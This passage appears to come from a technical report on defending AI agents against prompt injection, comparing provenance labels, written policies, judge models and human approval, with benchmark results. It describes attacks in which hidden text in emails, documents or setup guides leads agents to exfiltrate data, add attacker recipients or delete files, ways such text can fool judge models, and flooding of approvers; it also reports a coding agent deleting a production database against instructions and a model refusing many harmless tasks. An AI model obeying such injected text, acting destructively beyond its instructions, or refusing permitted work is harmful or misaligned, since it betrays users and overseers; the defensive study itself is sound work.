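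### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with a lead agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

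The first two agents treated that instruction as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The lead agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. A CaMeL planner treats its user's request as trusted, and the notification agent's user was the lead agent. The notification agent's planner therefore treated the attacker's words as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

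One proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The instruction channel may not contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving planner can't read what is in the data channel. The interpreter enforces the separation and passes the labels on with the data. An organisation with several assistants needs something like this because the gate on the notification agent can't recover a label that the lead agent dropped.

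### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers have tested most of these systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. The original version paired 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising the day's appointments, with attacker goals, such as obtaining a security code from the user's mail, to produce 629 attack cases. The current version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

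The attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for example in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too. They report three measures:

- benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
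- utility under attack, the share of attack cases in which it completes the task without harmful side effects
- attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met

### How many attacks succeed, and how much work is lost

The first results for FIDES, from May 2025, used GPT-4o, now an old model. Against an unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded, and against FIDES with its policies, none did. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policies, by 8 percentage points. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50 percent of tasks and the basic agent 42 percent, while the unprotected agent completed 84 percent. Hiding text in variables therefore recovered only a small part of the work lost to the policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent grew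 to 16 points.

Palumbo and colleagues later compared FIDES's policy with one of their own, again on GPT-4o. In every row below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The tool filter in the second row uses a model to decide which tools the agent may use, based on the request.

| Defence added to the reminder | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
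|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FORGE's policy checks whether the user requested an action's effect and whether its destination came from an acceptable source. It can therefore allow an email to Lena after the model has read the supplier's document, whereas FIDES's policy would block it. The difference in successful attacks is too small to matter. FORGE had stopped some of the attacks counted as successful, and without those, the success rates are 0.3 percent for FIDES's policy and 0.2 percent for FORGE's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, however, because it apparently used the benchmark's standard agent without FIDES's variables.

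The tool filter is a serious alternative to both policies because it kept more of the useful work, although two or three more attacks in every hundred succeeded. But it can't prevent misuse of a tool that the task needs, and most of an office assistant's tasks need email.

The October 2026 study by Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5, on a version of AgentDojo adapted so that several agents shared each task. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents relied on boundary laundering. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's security policies, so these reductions came entirely from fixing the plans in advance.

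On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, the completion rate of separate CaMeL agents was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of agents without CaMeL, and 13.4 points lower with the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models. Having to plan before seeing the data thus seems to hamper better models less.

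AgentDojo's fixed attacks are now too easy to show how much protection a gate adds to a strong model. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 cases with no defence, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 percent. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark looks like a security test. PromptArmor's results for newer models show that other attacks still work. For current models, AgentDojo is better for measuring how much legitimate work a gate blocks than how much harm it prevents.

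### When the task depends on outside text

The main objection to labels is that they block legitimate work whenever an assistant has to act on what an outsider wrote. How often this happens varies by job. Costa and colleagues found that only 5 percent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks had next steps that depended on what the agent read, compared with about 43 percent of its Slack and banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

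CaMeL does even worse on such work. AgentDyn, the less predictable benchmark also used to test ActGov, includes tasks such as making the changes to a code repository that John requested by email. A planner can't write the program for that task without seeing John's email. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, ran CaMeL on AgentDyn's 60 tasks with four models, and CaMeL completed none.

One reply is to let the user endorse particular sources. ROPE, the system that Ma and colleagues propose, begins with a model that reads only the request and some trusted account details. For each sensitive input, such as the recipient of a payment, this model chooses a rule about where the value may come from. Depending on the rule, ROPE can accept a value from:

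- the request itself or the user's own identity
- a message whose authenticated sender the user named
- a field in the user's own records that outsiders can't write to

Before each action that changes or sends something, ordinary code checks that the proposed value matches a complete value in an accepted source. For example, an address at evil.com doesn't pass just because a trusted message mentions notevil.com.

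In one test, the user asked the agent to download a document from a link that Lily had emailed, summarise it and send her the summary. ROPE accepted the link and Lily's address because the mail system confirmed that the message came from her. An attacker could have written "I am Lily" but couldn't have sent it from her account. DRIFT, a rival system that compares each action with a plan made from the request, had guessed a different address for Lily, so it rejected the real one and the summary went to the wrong address.

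An undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 percent of AgentDyn's tasks and let 49.6 percent of attacks succeed. Adding ROPE reduced these figures to 36.7 and 0.3 percent. Among the other defences that kept attacks low, DRIFT completed the most tasks, at 18.3 percent. Ma and colleagues then used software that repeatedly rewrote each attack to get past the defence. With Qwen3-235B, this raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1 to 28.5 percent but made almost no difference against ROPE, because rewording an email doesn't change who sent it.

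ROPE still depends on the model that sets the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 loosened only 2 of the default rules across the 60 tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and attack success rose to 5.8 percent. A company can forbid any loosening. This stopped every attack in the test, but with the cheaper models the agent then completed only 15 to 18 percent of its tasks.

Endorsement is also safe only if the named person is honest. If the employee says "do what the supplier asks in his latest email" and the supplier is the attacker, ROPE may accept an address from that email. A confidentiality label on the price file would still stop the theft, because the supplier isn't one of the file's permitted readers. An organisation that lets users endorse outsiders therefore needs to check where its data may go as well as where its instructions come from.

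Narrower labels are another answer to the objection. A mail server can authenticate a sender's address even though the body of the message is untrusted, so the two can have different labels. FORGE's results suggest that checking individual inputs recovers a good deal of work. But somebody has to choose the labels for every tool, and simple choices can be wrong. GitHub's tool server, for instance, labels everything in private repositories as trusted. If a colleague copied a customer's message into one, any instructions in that message would count as trusted.

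The gate can also ask the user when the labels are not enough to decide. A sample Microsoft policy for posting in a Teams channel allows the message if nothing untrusted influenced the call, or if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the people who would see the information for the first time.

Labels can make such questions less frequent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measured how many approvals agents needed across a set of tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent needed 48.2 on average, the same agent with labels needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8 while completing about as many tasks. In a test with o4-mini, Prudentia, a newer planner built on FIDES's code, roughly halved the number again, from 36.8 to 19.2, but completed slightly fewer tasks. These figures don't measure how carefully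 people would answer the remaining questions.

In some tasks, the correct value comes from the same place as an attacker's value would. Ma and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. The payee's account number appears only on the bill. ROPE treats the bill as text that anyone could have altered, so it refuses the payment. In ROPE's tests without attacks, 96 failed runs included a refusal, and in 83 of them the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

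For regular suppliers, a company can avoid the problem by keeping their account numbers in its own records, which ROPE can accept as a source. When a new supplier sends its first bill, the origin of the account number can't show whether it is genuine, so someone has to judge whether the payment makes sense.

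## Can a second language model act as the gate?

An organisation could leave decisions like the one about a new supplier's first bill to a judge model, a second language model that reads each proposed action and decides whether to allow it.

Many ordinary company rules, such as "Don't tell outsiders about unreleased results", also depend on what a message means. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a plain AgentCore rule can use only the caller's identity and the inputs of the tool call. It can compare an email's recipient with a list or search the body for a fixed phrase, but it can't recognise a paragraph that describes the quarter's sales in different words.

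A judge can also compare an action with the employee's request. In the invented case, the employee asked about a delivery date, but the hijacked email to the partner contains the company's prices. Anyone who read the request and the email would notice the mismatch, even without a label on the price file or a record of what the model had opened.

### How Google's judge checks a tool call

Google offers a judge of this kind, called semantic governance policies, on its Gemini platform. The feature was still in preview in November 2026, when *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) described it. An administrator writes the rules in plain English, and the judge applies them without translating them into a formal language. This avoids losing meaning in translation, but it also means that no software can prove that two rules conflict, and Google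 leaves it to the administrator to avoid contradictions.

Google Cloud describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The agent's model replies to a request with a proposed tool call.
2. Agent Gateway intercepts the reply before it reaches the agent and looks up the rules for that agent.
3. The gateway sends the judge the proposed call, the rules, the user's prompt, the chat history and the descriptions of the available tools.
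4. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. The call has to pass both checks.
5. If it passes, the reply goes on to the agent unchanged. If it fails, a denial message replaces the call, and the tool never runs.

The intent check is on by default and works even if nobody has written any rules. For example, if the user asks for a summary of her calendar and the model proposes to send an email, the judge should reject the email.

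Google illustrates both checks with a finance team's agent that can find and read shared files, delete drafts and send email. The team's one rule is that until the company announces its earnings, the agent may send the quarterly results only to @example.com addresses, even if the request is urgent, comes from a senior person or concerns someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. An email to the company's controller passes both checks.

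The agent then proposes an email to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account, and the rule check blocks it. An employee might want to send that email, so the intent check alone could have let it through. A written rule could also have caught the two addresses, but without a label on the results it would have had to block harmless emails to the investor too.

In the last example, the agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The intent check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. Google lets administrators switch the intent check off. If one had done so here, the rule about quarterly results would have been little help, because it doesn't mention deletions.

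The judge examines only tool calls, not ordinary conversation, so it would not examine the image address in an attack like EchoLeak. Google has a separate product, Model Armor, for scanning responses.

### What the judge doesn't see or know

Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She advises customers to start with a dry run, which logs each verdict but lets every call proceed, and to keep their other controls, including legal and compliance reviews. A dry run can give a company a rough error rate, but the gate may still block a call that it would have allowed last week.

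The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so any fact that a rule depends on has to be in one of them. In the finance example, someone has to put the earnings date in the agent's instructions. If the company moves the date and nobody updates the instructions, the judge may apply the rule to the wrong period.

The judge doesn't evaluate every call. Many applications stream a model's response, receiving it in pieces as the model writes it, and the judge can't evaluate streamed responses. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* tells developers to turn streaming off. The administrator also has to list the address patterns of the model services that the agents use, and calls from a service missing from that list don't reach the judge. If the judge is unavailable, Google's sample configuration blocks the calls.

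The judge may also accept an unverified statement. In an example from Google Cloud, a rule forbids an agent from starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. When the user says the plan looks great and asks the agent to launch it, the judge blocks the call because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that her manager has approved the $50,000 budget and gives the manager's email address. The judge now allows the call, although its only evidence of approval is the user's statement. A temporal rule in AgentCore would instead look for an approval that the gateway had recorded. A company that needs proof of approval should use such a record.

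### Hard and soft enforcement

*From Alignment to Access Control*, the September 2026 framework from IBM Research, helps decide which rules to give a judge. It separates how precise a rule is from how reliably it is enforced. A strict rule has an exact definition, such as a list of forbidden words, while a fuzzy rule, such as a ban on hateful speech, needs interpretation. Hard enforcement is deterministic and often comes with guarantees. Soft enforcement relies on a machine-learning model and can't guarantee success.

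Soft enforcement is reasonable for a fuzzy rule because no firmer enforcement is available. According to the framework, it is the wrong choice for a strict rule that ordinary software could enforce. The framework calls the worst version "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which a developer writes the rule into the model's prompt and hopes the model will comply. In one incident it cites, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary access control could have prevented the deletion.

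Google's judge improves on a prompt because the agent can't skip the check and the gateway reliably carries out the verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, though, because it comes from a language model. Google advises rule authors to write exact limits, since a language model handles "$50" better than "reasonable". Its examples of good rules include a $50 cap on account credits and a 72-hour limit on rented servers. Cedar could enforce both limits exactly without a model, so the judge is probably most reliable on the rules that least need a model.

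### When the same text reaches both models

A judge is also a language model, so the text that fooled the assistant might fool the judge too, if the judge reads it. Google's judge receives the chat history, but Google's overview doesn't specify whether that includes the contents of documents the agent has opened. If the history includes them, the hidden text in the planning document reaches both models.

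Suppose an attack fools the assistant 10 percent of the time, and the judge misses 10 percent of harmful actions. If the two errors were independent, only 1 percent of attacks would succeed. But the judge matters only when the assistant has already been fooled, so the correct calculation is:

P(attack succeeds) = P(assistant fooled) × P(judge fooled, given that the assistant was fooled)

If the same wording tends to fool both models, the second probability could be far above 10 percent, and the judge would add little protection. The IBM framework therefore advises developers not to use a model to guard itself. Attacks adapted to model-based defences have defeated several of them, including all three specialised guards in an evaluation the framework cites.

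One way to reduce the danger is to keep hostile text away from the judge. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a judge model, instead of a human, approves actions before they run. According to the security company Backslash Security, this judge receives only the user's messages and the proposed tool call. Anthropic removes file contents, tool outputs and the agent's own reasoning because a hijacked agent could otherwise persuade the judge to approve its plan. The judge doesn't check file reads and edits within the project. It gives every other action a quick yes or no, then reviews any it rejects again, more slowly, to reduce false alarms.

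Anthropic was confident enough in this judge to make it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It was still optional for enterprise customers then.

Restricting what the judge sees leaves it with less context for its decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the judge may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it lacks context about the user's systems. If the user says "do what the supplier asks in his latest email", a judge that can't see the email has trouble telling which actions the user wants, as does a model that writes a policy without reading it. An attacker's text can also still reach the judge inside the proposed call, for example in the body of an email.

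A company can also limit the damage from a fooled judge by requiring every action to pass both a fixed, written policy and the judge. Even a judge that approved everything would then leave the company no worse off than with the written policy alone. Google says its judge adds to access controls and never overrides them. The drawback of requiring both approvals is that the judge's mistaken refusals add to those from the written policy.

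Finally, the judge can pass doubtful cases to a person. Claude Code eventually prompts the user for permission if an agent keeps proposing blocked actions. Similarly, *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, suggests that an application can block actions with high classifier scores, send unclear ones to a reviewer and only log the rest.

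### AgentCore rules that use a classifier's score

AWS added such scores to AgentCore's written rules in June 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A forbid rule can send part of a tool call to a classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The rule blocks the call if the score is above a threshold. Because the classifier is part of a forbid rule, it can only tighten the policy.

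The classifiers look for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information such as passwords. Unlike Google's judge, they don't compare an action with the user's request, so they would probably miss the prices in the hijacked email to the partner. The prompt-attack classifier would be more useful on the supplier's document. AgentCore can also check what a tool returns, so the gateway could withhold the document before the assistant's model reads the hidden text.

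In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested a rule against violent content with the default threshold of 0.2. In one set-up, the rule blocked an English threat every time but a Japanese one only three times out of four. Jinno suspects that the Japanese text's score fluctuated around the threshold. AWS promises "deterministic enforcement" in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, but for these rules only the comparison with the threshold is deterministic.

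Jinno also found that a rule for checking an agent's answers blocked every streamed answer, including harmless ones. This is safer than letting unchecked answers through, but a company that turned on the rule without testing it might find that its assistant had stopped working.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends choosing a threshold by starting with a reasonable guess, such as 0.7, and running the rule for days or weeks without enforcing it. If the company has no labelled test set, staff then read samples of requests with high, middling and low scores and mark each as harmless or malicious. The log also shows how many outcomes the rule would have changed. However, ordinary traffic may contain few attacks, so this method is better at estimating how much legitimate work a rule would block than how many attacks it would stop.

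### AgentBouncer and a judge that can loosen the rules

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the judge more power. It protects agents that write software. Like ActPlane, it works at the operating system, intercepting a program's requests to read a file, start another program or contact a server. A fixed profile of 60 entries allows routine operations, such as running standard system programs. The judge can allow operations that the profile doesn't cover.

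AgentBouncer's judge receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the operation itself, but not the output of earlier tools. It assesses whether the operation is necessary and whether it is safe. It must reject any operation it deems unsafe, and the less necessary an operation seems, the more confidence in its safety the judge requires. AgentBouncer reuses each verdict for the rest of the task.

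Sending few decisions to the judge saves money and time. An average task without an attack involved 28,167 decisions. The profile settled 96.7 percent of them and stored verdicts settled nearly all the others, which left about eight for the judge. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every decision to the judge would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task. With the profile and the stored verdicts, AgentBouncer added less than half a cent and 47 seconds, but the average task was still 79 percent slower.

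Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks planted in real programming tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and judge. They also ran the fixed profile without the judge. They compared AgentBouncer with other defences, including AgentSpec, which uses handwritten rules, and Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
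| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed profile alone | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Fixed profile and judge (AgentBouncer) | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama Guard on each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% |

The fixed profile stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from saving changes to the code. The judge allowed that work again but let through 36 attacks. Most of these were steps that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Llama Guard let through about as many attacks and refused so many harmless calls that the agent finished almost nothing. Using a model as the gate therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do useful work.

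The results partly support the worry about hostile text. Attacks succeeded 14.1 percent of the time when the attacker's words were in the task description, which the judge reads, and 7.1 percent of the time when the attack was hidden in a tool or in the project's code. The judge also made mistakes because it had too little information. It could see that a program was trying to write to a file that runs when a user opens a command line, but not what the program would write, and 5 of the 20 attacks of this type succeeded.

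Joos and Pradel also tried DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, and attack success fell to 7.7 percent. They did not pair an agent with a different model as judge, so the experiment can't show how much that would help.

### Rules, provenance and judges compared

| | Written rules | Provenance | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Conditions on the user, the tool and its inputs and, in some systems, on earlier actions | Where data came from and who may receive it | Rules that depend on meaning, and whether an action fits the request |
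| Repeatability | The same call with the same history gets the same verdict | The same call with the same labels gets the same verdict | The same call can get different verdicts |
| Cost | Little computing, but people have to write the rules and keep them up to date | Someone has to label every tool and data source, and cautious labels block legitimate work | Rules are quick to write, but each new verdict needs a model call |
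| Exposure to injection | Hostile wording can't change the verdict, but an attacker can use any action the rules permit | Hostile wording can't change the verdict, but a wrong or missing label can let an attack through | Hostile wording can change the verdict if it reaches the judge |

Each model call in the table's cost row is small. In a sample log entry from Google, one verdict on a refund used 1,859 tokens, and AgentBouncer's judge took about 3.3 seconds per decision. If an office assistant makes a dozen tool calls for a task, a judge could check each one, though the employee might notice the delay.

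The finance team could use all three methods for its rule about quarterly results. It could label the files that contain the results and write a forbid rule that blocks sending anything derived from them to an address outside @example.com. A fooled judge couldn't override that rule. The judge would check emails that the labels miss, such as one containing figures that an employee typed into her request from memory.

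## What happens when the gate refuses or asks a person?

A gate that can only allow or block an action must do one or the other, even with too little information to decide well. The FORGE policy, for example, blocks the harmless question about delivery once the model has read both the supplier's document and the price file. A gate can avoid some of these mistakes by holding the action and either asking a person or letting the assistant carry on and deciding later, based on what the assistant does next.

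*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the gate blocks actions covered by a deny rule, allows those covered by an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. Better rules leave fewer requests for that person to handle.

### One held email, from proposal to sending

Suppose the gate holds the question to the partner. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a gateway called ASU that would handle it as follows:

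1. The model proposes a send_email call to orders@partner.example. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, stores it and computes a digest, a short code that would change if any part of the call changed.
2. The policy requires approval, so the gateway gives the assistant only a reference number.
3. The employee opens the gateway's approval page on her phone. It shows the recipient, subject and text from the stored call. The assistant's own explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
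4. She approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key kept on her phone. The phone signs a code computed from the digest, the reference number and a one-time value.
5. The assistant repeats its request with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored email. If the assistant submits different text this time, the gateway sends nothing.

If the supplier's hidden text had made the model add the company's prices, the employee would have them on her screen before she approved.

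### What a sound approval needs

The model must not be able to supply the answer itself. A "yes" typed into the chat is therefore not enough if the assistant, or anyone impersonating the employee, can also write there. The person who answers must also have the authority to decide. Kodathala and colleagues recount a red-team exercise in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, but the unauthorised person who had requested the reset gave both confirmations. In the invented company, the employee can approve a question about delivery, but perhaps only the finance director can approve the release of the price file.

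In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, asking for approval in a trusted window on the agent's own machine worked about as well as asking on a phone, although the simulated attacker never controlled that machine's display. If an assistant can't run code on the employee's computer, an ordinary approval window outside the chat may therefore be enough, without a second device.

Ordinary software has to write what the approver sees, using the actual call. In one test, an agent had to email a report to the user's boss and added a blind copy to an attacker. Fifteen current language models, acting as approvers, all approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the blind copy. All of them refused it when they saw the actual recipients. Across 23 attacks, the share they refused rose from 30 to 98 percent. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because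 the test emails contained obvious placeholder text. The test had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how many people would notice the blind copy.

The approval also has to cover the exact action that runs. Similarly, European payment rules make a customer's approval code valid only for the amount and payee she saw. Many agent frameworks don't offer this protection by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten and could measure it in eight. In four of those, the action could be changed after a person had approved it.

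Even when a command exactly matches its approval, the approval doesn't control everything that follows. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested a coding agent that had approval to save one set of changes. In 9 of 20 runs, a script already in the project added another file to the save, although the approved command had not changed. Wang's prototype safeguard stopped another agent from using an approval, but it made almost no difference to side effects like this one. Similarly, in an office, someone who approves an email to a mailing list sees the list's name but may not know who is on it.

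An approval should work only once and should expire. If nobody answers a request, the gate should deny it, just as it should fail closed when its policy engine doesn't answer. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, for example, when Claude Code runs unattended in its default mode, it denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or a hook allows the call.

### How often people notice a harmful request

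Willison predicted in 2023 that "dialog fatigue" would defeat human approval, and data from coding agents largely support him. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can be critical when the question seems worth their attention.

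Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's judge model, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The difference is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than employees working on their own files.

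Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Of 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval. Prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files played a part in 31, including some of those 80.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or announcing the user's trip publicly. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching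 actions.

A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved them 46.1 percent of the time. Some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people allowed. The study is therefore better evidence about overeager assistants than about attackers.

A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that approved every action. When asked, participants had approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead. An organisation that leaves the rules to its employees may therefore get a lot of approval prompts and little extra protection.

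### What a better approval screen changes

The approval screen can make a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An injected instruction makes the agent build a file from the full invoice data, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the approver needs to know what the file contains.

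| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

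The statement in the last row would tell the approver that the attachment came from the full invoice data. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement probably helped too, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the statement, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statement made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

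The volunteers knew their job was to review requests, and every second request was harmful. An employee who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of them.

### Which actions should go to a person?

Often only the employee knows whether she wanted an action, which is the best argument for asking people to confirm every consequential one. But even with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Asking more often would probably make that worse, so human approval shouldn't be the only protection for the price file.

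If the gate has good grounds to refuse an action, it should refuse without asking. In Yan's study, the model had identified every unrequested action, but almost half of them went ahead because the system asked a person instead of refusing. A company that never wants its prices sent to outsiders should therefore block such emails outright. The gate can allow and log changes that are easy to undo, such as edits to a private draft.

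The actions left for a person to approve are those that are hard to undo, that the rules and labels can't settle, and that the approver can check against something she knows. The question to the partner qualifies because the employee knows what she asked for and can read a short email in full. A first payment to a new supplier also qualifies if someone confirms the account number by phoning a number that didn't come from the bill. Despite its confidence in auto mode, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

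Narrow standing permissions can reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that limits a standing permission to calls with similar inputs, so that permission to read source code doesn't also cover passwords. In a study with 16 participants, people chose these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool.

A careless approval does more harm when it grants a standing permission. ASU lets the approver "allow similar" actions, up to a set number and until an expiry date. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations of an attack that reuses such a permission for a new recipient, this option cut the attack's success rate from 20 percent to zero when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30 to 70 percent when the approver was careless.

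A hijacked model could also cause fatigue deliberately by sending requests until someone approves one. ASU therefore merges identical requests, shows one request at a time in each session and locks out the requester after three denials. Flooding always succeeded against the simulated approver without these limits, and succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time with them.

### Kairos and decisions at the last reversible moment

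Waiting can make a decision easier. *Kairos*, from October 2026, describes a monitor that can release an action's effect, refuse it or defer the decision. An effect is any change that becomes visible outside the agent's isolated environment, such as an edited file or a sent message. The monitor must decide before the effect becomes irreversible, which may be long after the model proposed the action.

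Whether and how Kairos holds an effect depends on the type of effect. It applies a file change to a copy that only the agent sees. It keeps an outgoing message at the boundary and gives the agent a stand-in reply so the agent can continue. It can't delay requests whose answers the agent needs, such as fetching a web page, so it decides on those immediately.

In the paper's main example, an attacker's set-up guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so a monitor that can only allow or block must risk either breaking normal work or leaving a hostile script in place. Kairos stages the script in the copy. When the agent saves its work, the script tries to send a private key to an outsider. The policy blocks that request, and Kairos then discards the script as well.

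The formal reason for this advantage is that a monitor that can hold an action back and insert it later can enforce strictly more rules than one that can only allow or stop an action. The second kind can enforce only rules whose violation is apparent from the events so far.

For each effect, Kairos works through these checks:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the effect, Kairos refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources, and the recipient may receive any sensitive data in it, Kairos releases it.
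3. Otherwise, Kairos defers it to a decider, which can be a person or a model.

The decider sees the user's task, the agent's steps and the origin of each value. It can't override a refusal by the policy, so an attacker who persuades it can only get deferred effects approved.

The researchers tested Kairos on three benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as the decider. AutoDojo is a version of AgentDojo in which the attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with Kairos.

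| Benchmark and agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

Deferring actions instead of refusing them lets the agent complete many more tasks. When the researchers made Kairos refuse everything it would have deferred, the agent completed only 42.7 percent of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack, half as many as with deferral, and attack success barely changed. On AgentDyn, deferral worked less well under attack because later steps often needed a result that Kairos was still holding. The attacks that succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, a weakness that provenance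 systems and judges share.

These results come from older agents and simulated tools, and a model made every deferred decision within seconds. If a person took an hour, the assistant might spend that hour building on a stand-in reply. Kairos also doesn't check the text of the assistant's answer, so a company would still need another defence against attacks like EchoLeak. In AgentDojo runs without attacks, however, the policy released 83 percent of effects by itself, which is encouraging for human approval because a person would have far fewer requests to read.

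### What should the assistant be told after a refusal?

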